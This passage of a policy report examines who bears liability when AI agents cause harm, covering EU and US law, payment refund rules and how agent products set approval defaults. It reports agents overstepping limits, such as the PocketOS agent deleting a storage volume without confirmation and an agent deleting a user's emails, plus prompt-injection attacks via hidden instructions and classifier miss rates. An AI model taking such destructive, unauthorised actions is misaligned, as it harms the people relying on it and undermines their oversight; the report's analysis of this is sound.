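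The last row reflects the exclusion of *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damaged property. Even a private individual whose agent books the wrong flight therefore probably has no claim. The law professor who lost a year of lecture notes wouldn't have a claim either if it had happened in Europe, because the notes were for work.

So a bakery can't use the directive to recover its own loss, even if the owner trades under their own name. It can still sue under its contract or under national law, where it may have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

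The directive could even increase the bakery's liability. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, the customer might argue that the bakery is liable as the cake's manufacturer, because the cake was defective if it wasn't as safe as described. The agent's developer could respond that the harm came from wrong information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. If both were liable, Nguyen and colleagues note, the directive would hold them *jointly and severally* liable, so the customer could collect the full amount from either one. Whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other.

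A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to individuals under the directive, but businesses still face such limits. A term that limits a consumer's claim to $100 therefore wouldn't stop someone from recovering the full cost of restoring their photographs.

### Where the type or size of deployer already matters

The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A freelancer whose agent sends invoices is therefore a deployer, but a person whose agent books their gym classes is not. Ordinary liability law has no such exemption, so if the gym-booking agent removed a stranger from the queue for a class, the stranger could in principle sue the person using the agent.

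Small firms face lower maximum fines under the AI Act. The maximum for breaking most of the rules that apply to deployers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A bakery with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000, and a company with a turnover of €1 billion at most €30 million. Without the exception, the bakery's maximum would be 15 times its turnover. The exception doesn't reduce what the bakery owes a victim, because these fines go to the authorities.

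The Product Liability Directive protects small firms only when they make software. Suppose a five-person start-up supplies a payment module that an accounting company builds into its agent. If the start-up qualifies as a micro or small enterprise, the accounting company can agree in their contract not to recover from it any compensation paid to a victim, but the victim can still sue the start-up.

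Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. A bakery with eight staff whose agent rejects applicants because of their religion may therefore be outside Title VII, though state law may still apply. California's SB 53 places its safety duties only on large developers. Neither law gives a small deployer a general defence when its agent harms a customer.

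### How mock jurors divide the blame

In many American cases, a jury decides how much each party was at fault. In an experiment from November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US residents to act as jurors in invented cases about generative AI. Each person judged two of four cases, and the victim lost $100,000 in every case.

In one case, a restaurant owner and the owner of an electronics shop share a web server, which the shop's owner manages. The restaurant owner gives an agent the server's password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website. The agent finds that the server is full and deletes old order data, most of it the shop's, without asking. The shop's owner has ignored two emails recommending free backups.

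The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the person who used the AI, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. (In the study, the AI company is the "deployer" and the restaurant owner is the "user"; here, they are the developer and the deployer.) Finally, the participants could revise their percentages after learning how the law would turn them into money.

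About 36% of participants initially blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) they moved at least some of it to the victim or the deployer rather than all of it to the developer. The deployer's share rose in 48 of them.

Most of the apparent shift in blame toward deployers may be arithmetic. Three participants initially gave the victim 10%, the developer 40%, the deployer 35% and the AI 15%. One of them then gave the victim 12%, the developer 47% and the deployer 41%, which are almost exactly the original proportions scaled up to replace the missing 15%. The 73% figure includes this change as blame moving to the deployer and the victim, because it is based on the assumption that the developer should absorb all of the AI's share.

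Nguyen and colleagues also counted only the verdicts that went beyond such scaling. On that measure, blame shifted to the victim or the deployer in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), and to the deployer in 16 (17%). Those 16 are about 4% of all the verdicts analysed. The experiment so gives little reason to think jurors single out deployers. But scaling still raises what a deployer owes. If each defendant pays only its own share, an increase in the deployer's share from 35% to 41% adds $6,000 on a $100,000 loss.

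The jurors gave the owner of the small shop that lost its data an average of 41% of the blame. That would cut the $100,000 claim to about $59,000 in a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of the blame. Some states award nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. In one group of 51 verdicts on this case, 17 put the owner's fault between 50% and 70%.

Learning about the financial consequences rarely changed the verdicts. Among participants who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as the one that bars victims who are half at fault from recovering damages, only 10 of 258 verdicts moved across the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this supports joint and several liability for careless developers and deployers of generative AI, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich defendant pay.

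Joint and several liability, which Nguyen and colleagues propose, would help victims but could hurt small deployers. Suppose a bakery's agent causes a customer to lose $100,000, and a jury finds the start-up that sold the agent 80% at fault and the bakery 20%. The start-up is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the bakery owes $20,000. Under joint and several liability, it owes the full $100,000. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the cost to small and medium-sized AI companies but expect the stronger incentives to justify it.

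The experiment didn't vary the deployer's size, so it can't show whether juries would treat small firms more leniently than large ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite older research by Valerie Hans, in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. That might help an owner who is sued personally. The experiment's participants all had university degrees and decided without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, so the exact percentages aren't a reliable forecast of jury decisions.

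### Sorting cases by how the person and the agent worked together

Yao wants courts to use the agent's log to classify the step that caused the harm, rather than have each jury decide from scratch how to divide the blame. A court would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals and actions connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's declared abilities and permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. The court would then use the answers to choose a rule that courts already apply to people or products.

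| How the harm arose | Existing rule | Who would mainly be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled each step | Product defects and warnings | The developer, if the tool was defective |
| A person set the goal and the agent's software chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer, unless the person controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| A person followed the agent's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if it concealed uncertainty, or the person if they ignored clear warnings |
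| The agent's actions no longer served the person's goal | An employee who abandons the job for a private errand | The developer |

The PocketOS deletion is a good test of Yao's rule because a small firm deployed the agent and other firms were harmed. Crane had set the agent a goal, which was to do a routine job in the staging environment. The agent deleted the storage volume to get past an obstacle to that job, so the harm can be traced back to the goal. The deletion was high-risk, and nobody confirmed it. The case seems to fit the second row of the table, so Yao's rule would probably put most of the liability on the companies that supplied the tools.

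Whether the agent had permission is harder to answer, because the token allowed the deletion but PocketOS's written rules forbade it, and Crane didn't know what the token could do. The agent had permission if the word means technical access, but not if it means what the deployer knowingly authorised. A small firm without an IT specialist would want courts to use the second meaning.

The rule also doesn't settle which supplier should pay. Cursor supplied the coding tool, Anthropic the model and Railway the system that accepted the deletion without confirmation. Yao would allow claims against more than one company, but the rental firms had dealt only with PocketOS. Exempting PocketOS from liability as a small deployer could leave them with a harder lawsuit against the three suppliers.

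The comparison with a contractor has a related weakness, because an agent can't be sued. If a builder working for the bakery carelessly damages the shop next door, the neighbour can sue the builder. If an agent causes the harm and the bakery isn't liable, the neighbour can sue only the developer, which may be a bankrupt start-up. Yao accepts that insurance or compensation funds may be needed where the liable party can't pay.

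Yao's last category is also hard to reconcile with AB 316. That category would free a deployer from liability if the agent's actions had stopped serving the deployer's goal altogether, which is close to the defence that California bars. A bakery might still avoid liability by arguing that the developer should have built in checks to detect the change, since AB 316 allows evidence of another party's fault. But showing that the agent had stopped serving the bakery's goal would not be enough on its own.

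The scheme fits *Moffatt* well. The case belongs in the third row because Moffatt followed a chatbot's advice, which the chatbot presented as settled fact. The tribunal also applied the same rule as that row, negligent misrepresentation. Yao hasn't yet tested the scheme against a wider set of court decisions.

Courts may rarely apply the four questions to small claims, because somebody has to obtain the log, understand it and explain it to the court. An enterprise with $50 million at stake can hire experts to do this, but it wouldn't make sense for a bakery that lost £1,840. Moffatt won without a lawyer because a screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough evidence.

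## Who pays when an agent spends money wrongly

A dispute over a few thousand dollars is rarely worth a lawsuit, but someone who paid by card or bank transfer may get the money back without suing. Payment rules divide losses between banks and their customers, and they treat individuals and firms differently. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with thieves and fraudsters in mind, not a customer's own software.

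Suppose a bakery owner or someone furnishing a home kitchen tells an agent to buy an electric oven for at most $1,500. The agent buys a gas oven for $3,000 from an honest dealer that doesn't take returns.

### Paying by credit card in the United States

Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use. *Comment for 1026.12*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, gives the limit as $50 or whatever the thief obtained before the cardholder reported it, whichever is less. If a thief orders the oven online using only the card number, the cardholder owes nothing, because the card company had no way to identify the user.

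The agent's purchase probably doesn't count as unauthorised. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* explains that use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it and the cardholder gets no benefit. Here the buyer gave the agent the card and received an oven. The CFPB commentary covers the similar case of a relative or coworker who is allowed to use the card but exceeds their authority. The cardholder is liable unless they have already told the card company that the person may no longer use it. By that rule, the buyer owes the full $3,000.

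Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, points out that an agent isn't a relative or a coworker and that regulators haven't applied these definitions to AI agents. That may not help the buyer, though. If a court treats the agent as a tool, like a web browser, the buyer made the purchase. If it decides that the company running the agent made the purchase, the buyer still gave that company access to the card.

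The buyer has a better argument if a criminal used hidden instructions to make the agent pay a fake dealer. Under the commentary, a transaction is unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud. A court would still have to decide whether planting an instruction for an agent counts as initiating the payment.

Regulation Z also lets consumers raise a claim against the card company if a merchant won't resolve it, up to the amount they still owe on the purchase. This would help if the dealer had sent a broken oven, but the dealer sent what the agent ordered, so the buyer probably has no claim.

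The $50 limit also applies to business cards, but most other parts of the rule don't, according to *Does the Truth in Lending Act apply to credit cards*, a page from the OCC, a US banking regulator. So if the bakery buys a broken oven, it doesn't have a consumer's right to raise the claim with the card company.

Larger firms can have less protection than the bakery. Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a card company that issues ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree with the organisation on different liability for unauthorised use. Under the CFPB commentary, the card company can't use this exception with a business that clearly couldn't hand out ten cards, such as one with three employees.

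### Paying from a US bank account

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, as Wolters Kluwer's *General Coverage of Regulation E* explains. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 if they take longer. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can also lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

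These limits probably don't apply to the agent's purchase either. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* says that a consumer who gives someone the means to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer notifies the bank. The means can be a card, a PIN or anything else that can start a transfer, which presumably includes a banking password. A consumer who wants to stop a misbehaving agent should therefore disconnect it and also tell the bank.

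If the bakery pays from its business account, Regulation E doesn't apply. Commercial transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The bank and the firm agree on a security procedure, such as a password followed by a code sent to the owner's phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm can bear the loss even when a thief sent the order. The firm can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the firm's staff or systems, but that is hard to prove if the password came from the owner's laptop.

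An agent using the bakery's own login would normally pass the security procedure, and the bakery gave it the login, so the $3,000 is the bakery's loss. Article 4A has one rule that could help with mistakes, which applies if the bank and the firm have also agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a check for duplicate payments. If the firm follows that procedure and the bank doesn't, the firm doesn't have to bear the loss from an error the bank would have caught by following it. A large company can ask its bank to set up checks like this for its agents, but the bakery will probably have to take whatever its bank offers to every small business.

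The type of account matters more here than the size of the business. The consumer rules could cover a freelance illustrator whose agent pays from a personal account, but they would not if the agent paid from a business account.

### Refunds for fraud victims in the UK

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send them money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, sets out the rules. The victim's bank must usually pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct an excess of up to £100. It then splits the cost equally with the bank that received the money. A bank can refuse to pay a customer who didn't take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's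 ability to protect themselves.

The scheme covers individuals, small charities and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and meet the same financial limits as the EU's micro firms. If a fraudster posing as an oven dealer persuades the owner of an eight-person bakery to transfer £3,000, the bakery gets back at least £2,900, with its bank and the fraudster's bank each paying half. A bakery with twelve staff has no right to a refund under the scheme.

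An agent's own error almost certainly falls outside the scheme, because nobody has deceived the customer. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. The supplier should return the second payment, but the bank owes nothing under the scheme. The scheme also excludes card payments, international transfers and disputes about the quality or delivery of goods.

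The rules are less clear when a fraudster deceives only the agent. Suppose the bakery's agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice and sends £3,000 to a criminal's account. The payment meets part of the definition of a scam, because the money didn't go to the person the owner meant to pay. But the definition also requires that a consumer was deceived into authorising the payment, and the owner may never have seen the invoice. The bank might therefore call the payment unauthorised, but UK banks have separate duties to refund unauthorised payments. The scheme also expects customers to pay attention to their bank's warnings, and an agent might click through a warning that its owner never sees.

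The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money they lost, or £316 million, in the scheme's first 18 months. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, fast enough to help many small firms pay that month's wages. But the 88% includes only claims that qualified, and about three in ten didn't. Frontier Economics used a wider definition that includes some payments outside the scheme, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and found that victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54% before the scheme. The rate varied from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because firms recorded data differently.

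### What card companies offer for agent purchases

Visa has added rules for agents to its general rulebook. According to Chargeflow, the October 2026 edition makes cardholders responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholders had made the payment themselves. The rules also require the agent to stay within the limits the cardholder set. If an agent spends $3,000 despite a $1,500 limit, it has broken Visa's rules and Visa can remove its provider from the programme, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. The rules don't include a separate procedure for disputes about agents.

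American Express, by contrast, announced in April 2026 that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's mistake, though it described this as a future benefit. According to the company's *The next generation of commerce*, the protection applies to its US credit cards and only to agents registered with the company. The agent must have sent American Express the instructions the cardholder confirmed, and the cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges resulting from the error.

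The buyer of the oven would have a good claim, since anyone can check whether an oven is electric and costs less than $1,500. Someone who had asked for a "really nice" oven might not, because American Express may reject claims based on subjective instructions. The card company is willing to cover agents' mistakes even though many insurers are trying to exclude them. Its exposure is probably small for now, since Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people were using agents to buy things.

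PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system, which stores the buyer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record. The record would prove, for example, that the buyer set a $1,500 limit, but it wouldn't determine who pays if the agent exceeded it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026 for some American subscribers, prompts the user to approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID. The user sees the seller, the items and the price first, so they have a chance to catch a mistake. If they approve the purchase anyway, they will find it hard to argue later that they never agreed to it. According to Chargeflow, under OpenAI's terms the company doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to.

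The loss can also fall on the dealer. If the buyer tells the card company that they never approved an online purchase, the dealer normally has to refund it unless it can prove that they did. The usual evidence includes the customer's device and browsing history, but an agent may leave no record of either. A small dealer can therefore lose $3,000 because of an agent it didn't choose, even though it sold exactly what the agent ordered. But if the sale went through a card network's agent programme, the buyer's card company typically bears the loss from fraud.

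### What regulators said in 2026

UK authorities have mostly asked questions so far. In March, the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether agent payments require new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). The same month, the competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* timeline. In July, the UK government acknowledged in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) that the main payment regulations predate AI, and asked whether the rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

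One option is for banks to split losses from agents' payments equally, as they do under the scam scheme. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that this could expose banks to significant losses because agents can make payments quickly and at scale. It suggests banks consider contracts that share the risk with agent developers.

### Whether refunds changed how banks and customers behave

The UK scheme is the best available test of what happens when firms have to cover their customers' losses. Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, or £73 million a year. Banks improved their monitoring, hired specialist fraud teams and delayed suspicious payments. One firm that hadn't belonged to a voluntary refund scheme called the new duty to refund customers "the main driver behind the investment".

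The strongest evidence comes from the banks that receive stolen money, which generally paid nothing before the scheme. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. But firms with weak controls had more room to improve. There was also no comparison group, because the duty applied to every firm at once. Frontier Economics concludes that the scheme was a key cause of the fall but can't say how much it contributed.

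The scheme costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But some fraud may have moved to international scams, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused that whole rise, and also prevented some scams that victims haven't yet reported, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits are probably larger, because fraud would likely have grown without the scheme.

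There is little sign of the moral hazard that economists would predict, in which protected customers become careless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and the PSR sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. But this evidence is weak. Banks told Frontier Economics that they find it hard to reject claims on that ground even when they think a customer was careless. And in a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, so most could not have taken extra risks because of it. By contrast, someone who signs up for an agent with a prominent refund guarantee would know about it from the start.

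A similar duty might also be less effective at preventing agent errors than at preventing scams. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, but it can't fix the software that confused a gas oven with an electric one. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted likewise complained that scams often start on online platforms and phone networks, which don't pay for the refunds. Developers would have to bear at least part of the cost for the duty to encourage better agents.

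The US and UK rules draw the line between consumers and businesses in different places.

| Protection | Individual | Firm with fewer than ten staff | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limit on unauthorised credit card use | $50 | $50 | $50, unless a firm with ten or more cards agrees otherwise |
| US right to raise a claim against a merchant with the card company | Yes | No | No |
| US consumer limits on unauthorised bank transfers | Yes | No, for a business account | No |
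| UK refunds for APP scams | Up to £85,000 | Up to £85,000, if turnover or balance sheet is at most €2 million | None |

It makes sense for the UK scheme to protect firms with fewer than ten staff, because their owners are about as easy to deceive as any other individual. But firms with 10 to 49 employees, which also typically lack an IT specialist, get no more protection from the scheme than a supermarket chain does.

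## What safety defaults do and how agent products set them

A safety default, such as a rule that a person must approve each new payee, can stop an agent from sending a bakery's money to the wrong place, whereas a refund repays the bakery afterward. The default doesn't protect deployers who turn it off or who approve payments without reading the approval screen.

### Why people keep default settings

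Most people keep the settings a product comes with. Some never get round to changing them, and others treat the defaults as the seller's advice, which is sensible if they have no better information. Changing a setting also takes effort, especially for an owner who must first work out what it does.

The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. About 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before the change, measured at a similar point in their employment. Many also kept the default contribution and the default investment fund, a combination that few employees had chosen before.

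The long-run effect on savings was much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues examined nine company plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because people changed jobs and withdrew their money when they left. Most people can keep a default that does only modest good. Approval screens could similarly disappoint if people leave them on but click through them.

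### Microsoft's security defaults

The closest tested case in business software is Microsoft's security defaults, a package of protections. The main one is multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app.

Few customers used MFA when it was optional. Miller (2025), an analyst who covers Microsoft's security products, puts the share at less than 2% of monthly users when the company first offered it to all organisations using its office software. Microsoft admitted that it had persuaded fewer customers to adopt such protections than it would like. It reports that when it switched on security defaults for 20 million customers with free accounts, 94% kept them. The gap is very large, although the first figure is a share of individual users, the second is a share of customers, and some of the free accounts may be barely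 in use.

Microsoft began applying the package to new organisations in October 2019. It requires all users to register for MFA. Administrators must use MFA every time they sign in, and everyone else must use it when Microsoft judges it necessary, based on factors such as location and device. The package also blocks older sign-in methods that can't support MFA.

In May 2022, Microsoft extended the package to existing customers who had never changed their security settings. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explained that many companies have no security experts and often no IT team, so nobody acts on advice to turn on MFA. Microsoft started with organisations that weren't using older sign-in methods, because the change would have locked out software that relied on those methods. An administrator could accept the new settings, postpone them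 for up to 14 days or refuse them.

Large organisations usually want more flexibility than Microsoft's security defaults allow. They can use a tool called Conditional Access to write their own rules, for instance to require multi-factor authentication for some applications and not others. According to Microsoft, this requires a paid licence, and the organisation must turn off the security defaults before its own rules can replace them. A small firm without that licence, such as a bakery, can only turn the free defaults on or off.

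Weinert reported that the 30 million organisations with security defaults experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. That overall group includes the protected organisations, so the figure understates the difference between organisations with and without the defaults. For example, if half of all organisations had the defaults and their rate of compromise was 0.2 times the average, the other half's rate would be 1.8 times the average. The protected half's rate would then be 89% lower than the unprotected half's (1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.8).

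But the two groups probably differed in other ways. Organisations with the defaults were mostly newer, and newer organisations tend to be smaller. If Microsoft counted compromised organisations rather than compromised accounts, a firm with five accounts would look safer than one with 5,000, even if both had the same settings. Microsoft didn't assign the defaults at random, and it reported the figures itself, so nobody can say how much of the 80% the defaults caused.

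Weinert's other statistic, that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lack MFA, also depends on how many accounts have MFA. If only 2% of all accounts had it, about 98% of hacked accounts would lack it even if MFA did nothing. Still, MFA does stop an attacker who has only a password, so the defaults have very probably prevented many break-ins.

An agent's approval screen is harder to design well than an MFA prompt. Most people need MFA only now and then, and they know whether they are trying to sign in. An agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, and the user has to judge each request.

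### What agents may do without asking

Coding agents have the most detailed published settings, and OpenAI's Codex is one of the main ones. According to the company's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex runs by default in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that the computer's operating system enforces. It can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the internet. Its web search uses stored copies of pages, which reduces the chance that it reads a recently planted instruction.

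Codex also always asks before taking an action that a connected app labels as destructive. This safeguard is useful only if the app's developer has applied the label.

The recommended starting mode depends partly on whether the user could undo a mistake. Codex recommends the mode that allows editing if the project folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, and read-only access otherwise. A freelance illustrator's folder of drawings would probably get the read-only recommendation. By default, Codex also can't write to the folder that holds the version history, so it can't erase the earlier copies.

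In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In *auto mode*, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic, most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, and the classifier checks nearly everything else. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

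A user can lift some of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous. A user can also add limits, such as "wait until I review". Anthropic warns that the software can lose such a limit when it condenses a long conversation. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails because it lost a limit this way. A rule in the settings file that forbids an action doesn't have this weakness and applies even in the mode that skips almost all other checks, but someone has to know how to write it.

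Both companies rely on version control to undo bad edits. That works for a programmer's files but not for an email, a bank transfer or a database that another company hosts.

A bakery is more likely to connect ChatGPT to its email and documents than to use a coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels for connected apps: ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or do everything without asking. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a record and making a purchase. ChatGPT Work, the mode for longer tasks, stops for approval before it submits a form, buys something or changes a setting, according to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*.

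### How the settings differ by plan

OpenAI gives small teams and enterprises different defaults for connected apps. On ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams, apps are on unless an administrator turns them off. New Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and apps that become available later are generally off until an administrator reviews them, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Google Drive actions, which include changes to documents and spreadsheets, are on by default for Business and off for Enterprise.

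The small firm's agent therefore starts with more access than the enterprise's, or at least can get it in fewer steps. Someone still has to connect the firm's Google account, and the approval levels still apply. OpenAI presumably expects an enterprise to have someone whose job is to review apps, and a small firm to give up on a product that doesn't work immediately.

Anthropic's defaults also differed by plan for a while. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Enterprise plans kept Manual mode as the default so that administrators had time to review the change, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed that split in September. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan, except for organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the American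 health-privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual mode.

| Setting | Individual plan | Small-team plan | Enterprise plan | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's starting mode, September 2026 | Auto | Auto | Manual | The user, within limits set by an administrator |
| Claude Code's starting mode, late November 2026 | Auto | Auto | Auto, or Manual with HIPAA settings | The user; an administrator can remove auto mode for everyone |
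| Codex's limits, June 2026 | Project folder only, internet off | Same | Same | The user; an enterprise administrator can set limits that users can't override |
| Apps in ChatGPT | The user connects each one | On | A selected set on, most new ones off | The user on an individual plan, otherwise an administrator |
| Google Drive actions in ChatGPT | The user connects the account | On | Off | Same as for apps |
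| "Always allow" button for an app's actions | Available for some connected accounts | Not available | Not available | OpenAI decides who sees it |
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Off | Off | Off | The user on individual and self-serve team plans, otherwise an administrator |

The plans differ most in the last column. In an enterprise, an administrator can impose limits that the clerk in accounts can't remove. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes these limits from starting values, which users can change during a session. In the bakery, nobody can stop the owner from loosening a setting when an approval screen gets in the way.

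Enterprises don't have complete control either. Employees can build their own agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. By default, such an agent needs a person's approval before it changes anything, but OpenAI lets the employee who built it alter that setting. A marketing assistant could remove the approval requirement for everyone who uses the agent.

Lockdown Mode, the last row of the table, is an optional stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data. It limits ChatGPT's web browsing to stored pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, so criminals have fewer ways to steal data through hidden instructions. OpenAI first offered it to Enterprise, education and healthcare customers, then extended it to individual and self-serve Business accounts in June 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*.

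A journalist who uses ChatGPT to read confidential files might gain a lot from Lockdown Mode. The bakery's owner wouldn't, because it turns off much of what makes an agent useful and isn't designed to prevent ordinary mistakes. It also doesn't affect Codex's internet access, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Users on individual and self-serve Business accounts can turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient but again lets an impatient owner remove the protection.

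### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job, so they do object to some things. But users can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, so the two rejection rates aren't really comparable.

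As of June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped. These users removed a protective default, while the retirement savers kept theirs, probably because the savers' default required no further action and the permission prompts kept interrupting.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

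Adding the human check to the automatic one would hardly have helped. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers had little reason to be careful, however, because they were working on a practice project with nothing to lose. They were also judging computer commands, which take some skill to read. A bakery owner who sees a request to pay £184,000 for flour needs no training to spot the mistake, and would lose their own money by approving it. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve long streams of technical commands, but much weaker evidence against asking them to approve an occasional payment.

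Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

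Automatic review can also fail. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions to get a job done, much as the PocketOS agent did, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

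After the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks has since fallen from 12% to 7%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts against auto mode succeeded. But with permission checks off in the same evaluation, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so nearly all the resistance came from the models rather than from auto mode.

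All of this comes from Anthropic's explanation of why it changed its own default, and it concerns programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The bakery's owner is unlikely to review every action carefully all day, but might manage it for a few payments a week.

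### Official guidance on who should do the work

In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad urged software manufacturers to take responsibility for how secure their customers are. Under this guidance, products should be secure by default, at no extra charge. Manufacturers should also replace "hardening guides", which tell customers how to tighten the settings, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing them.

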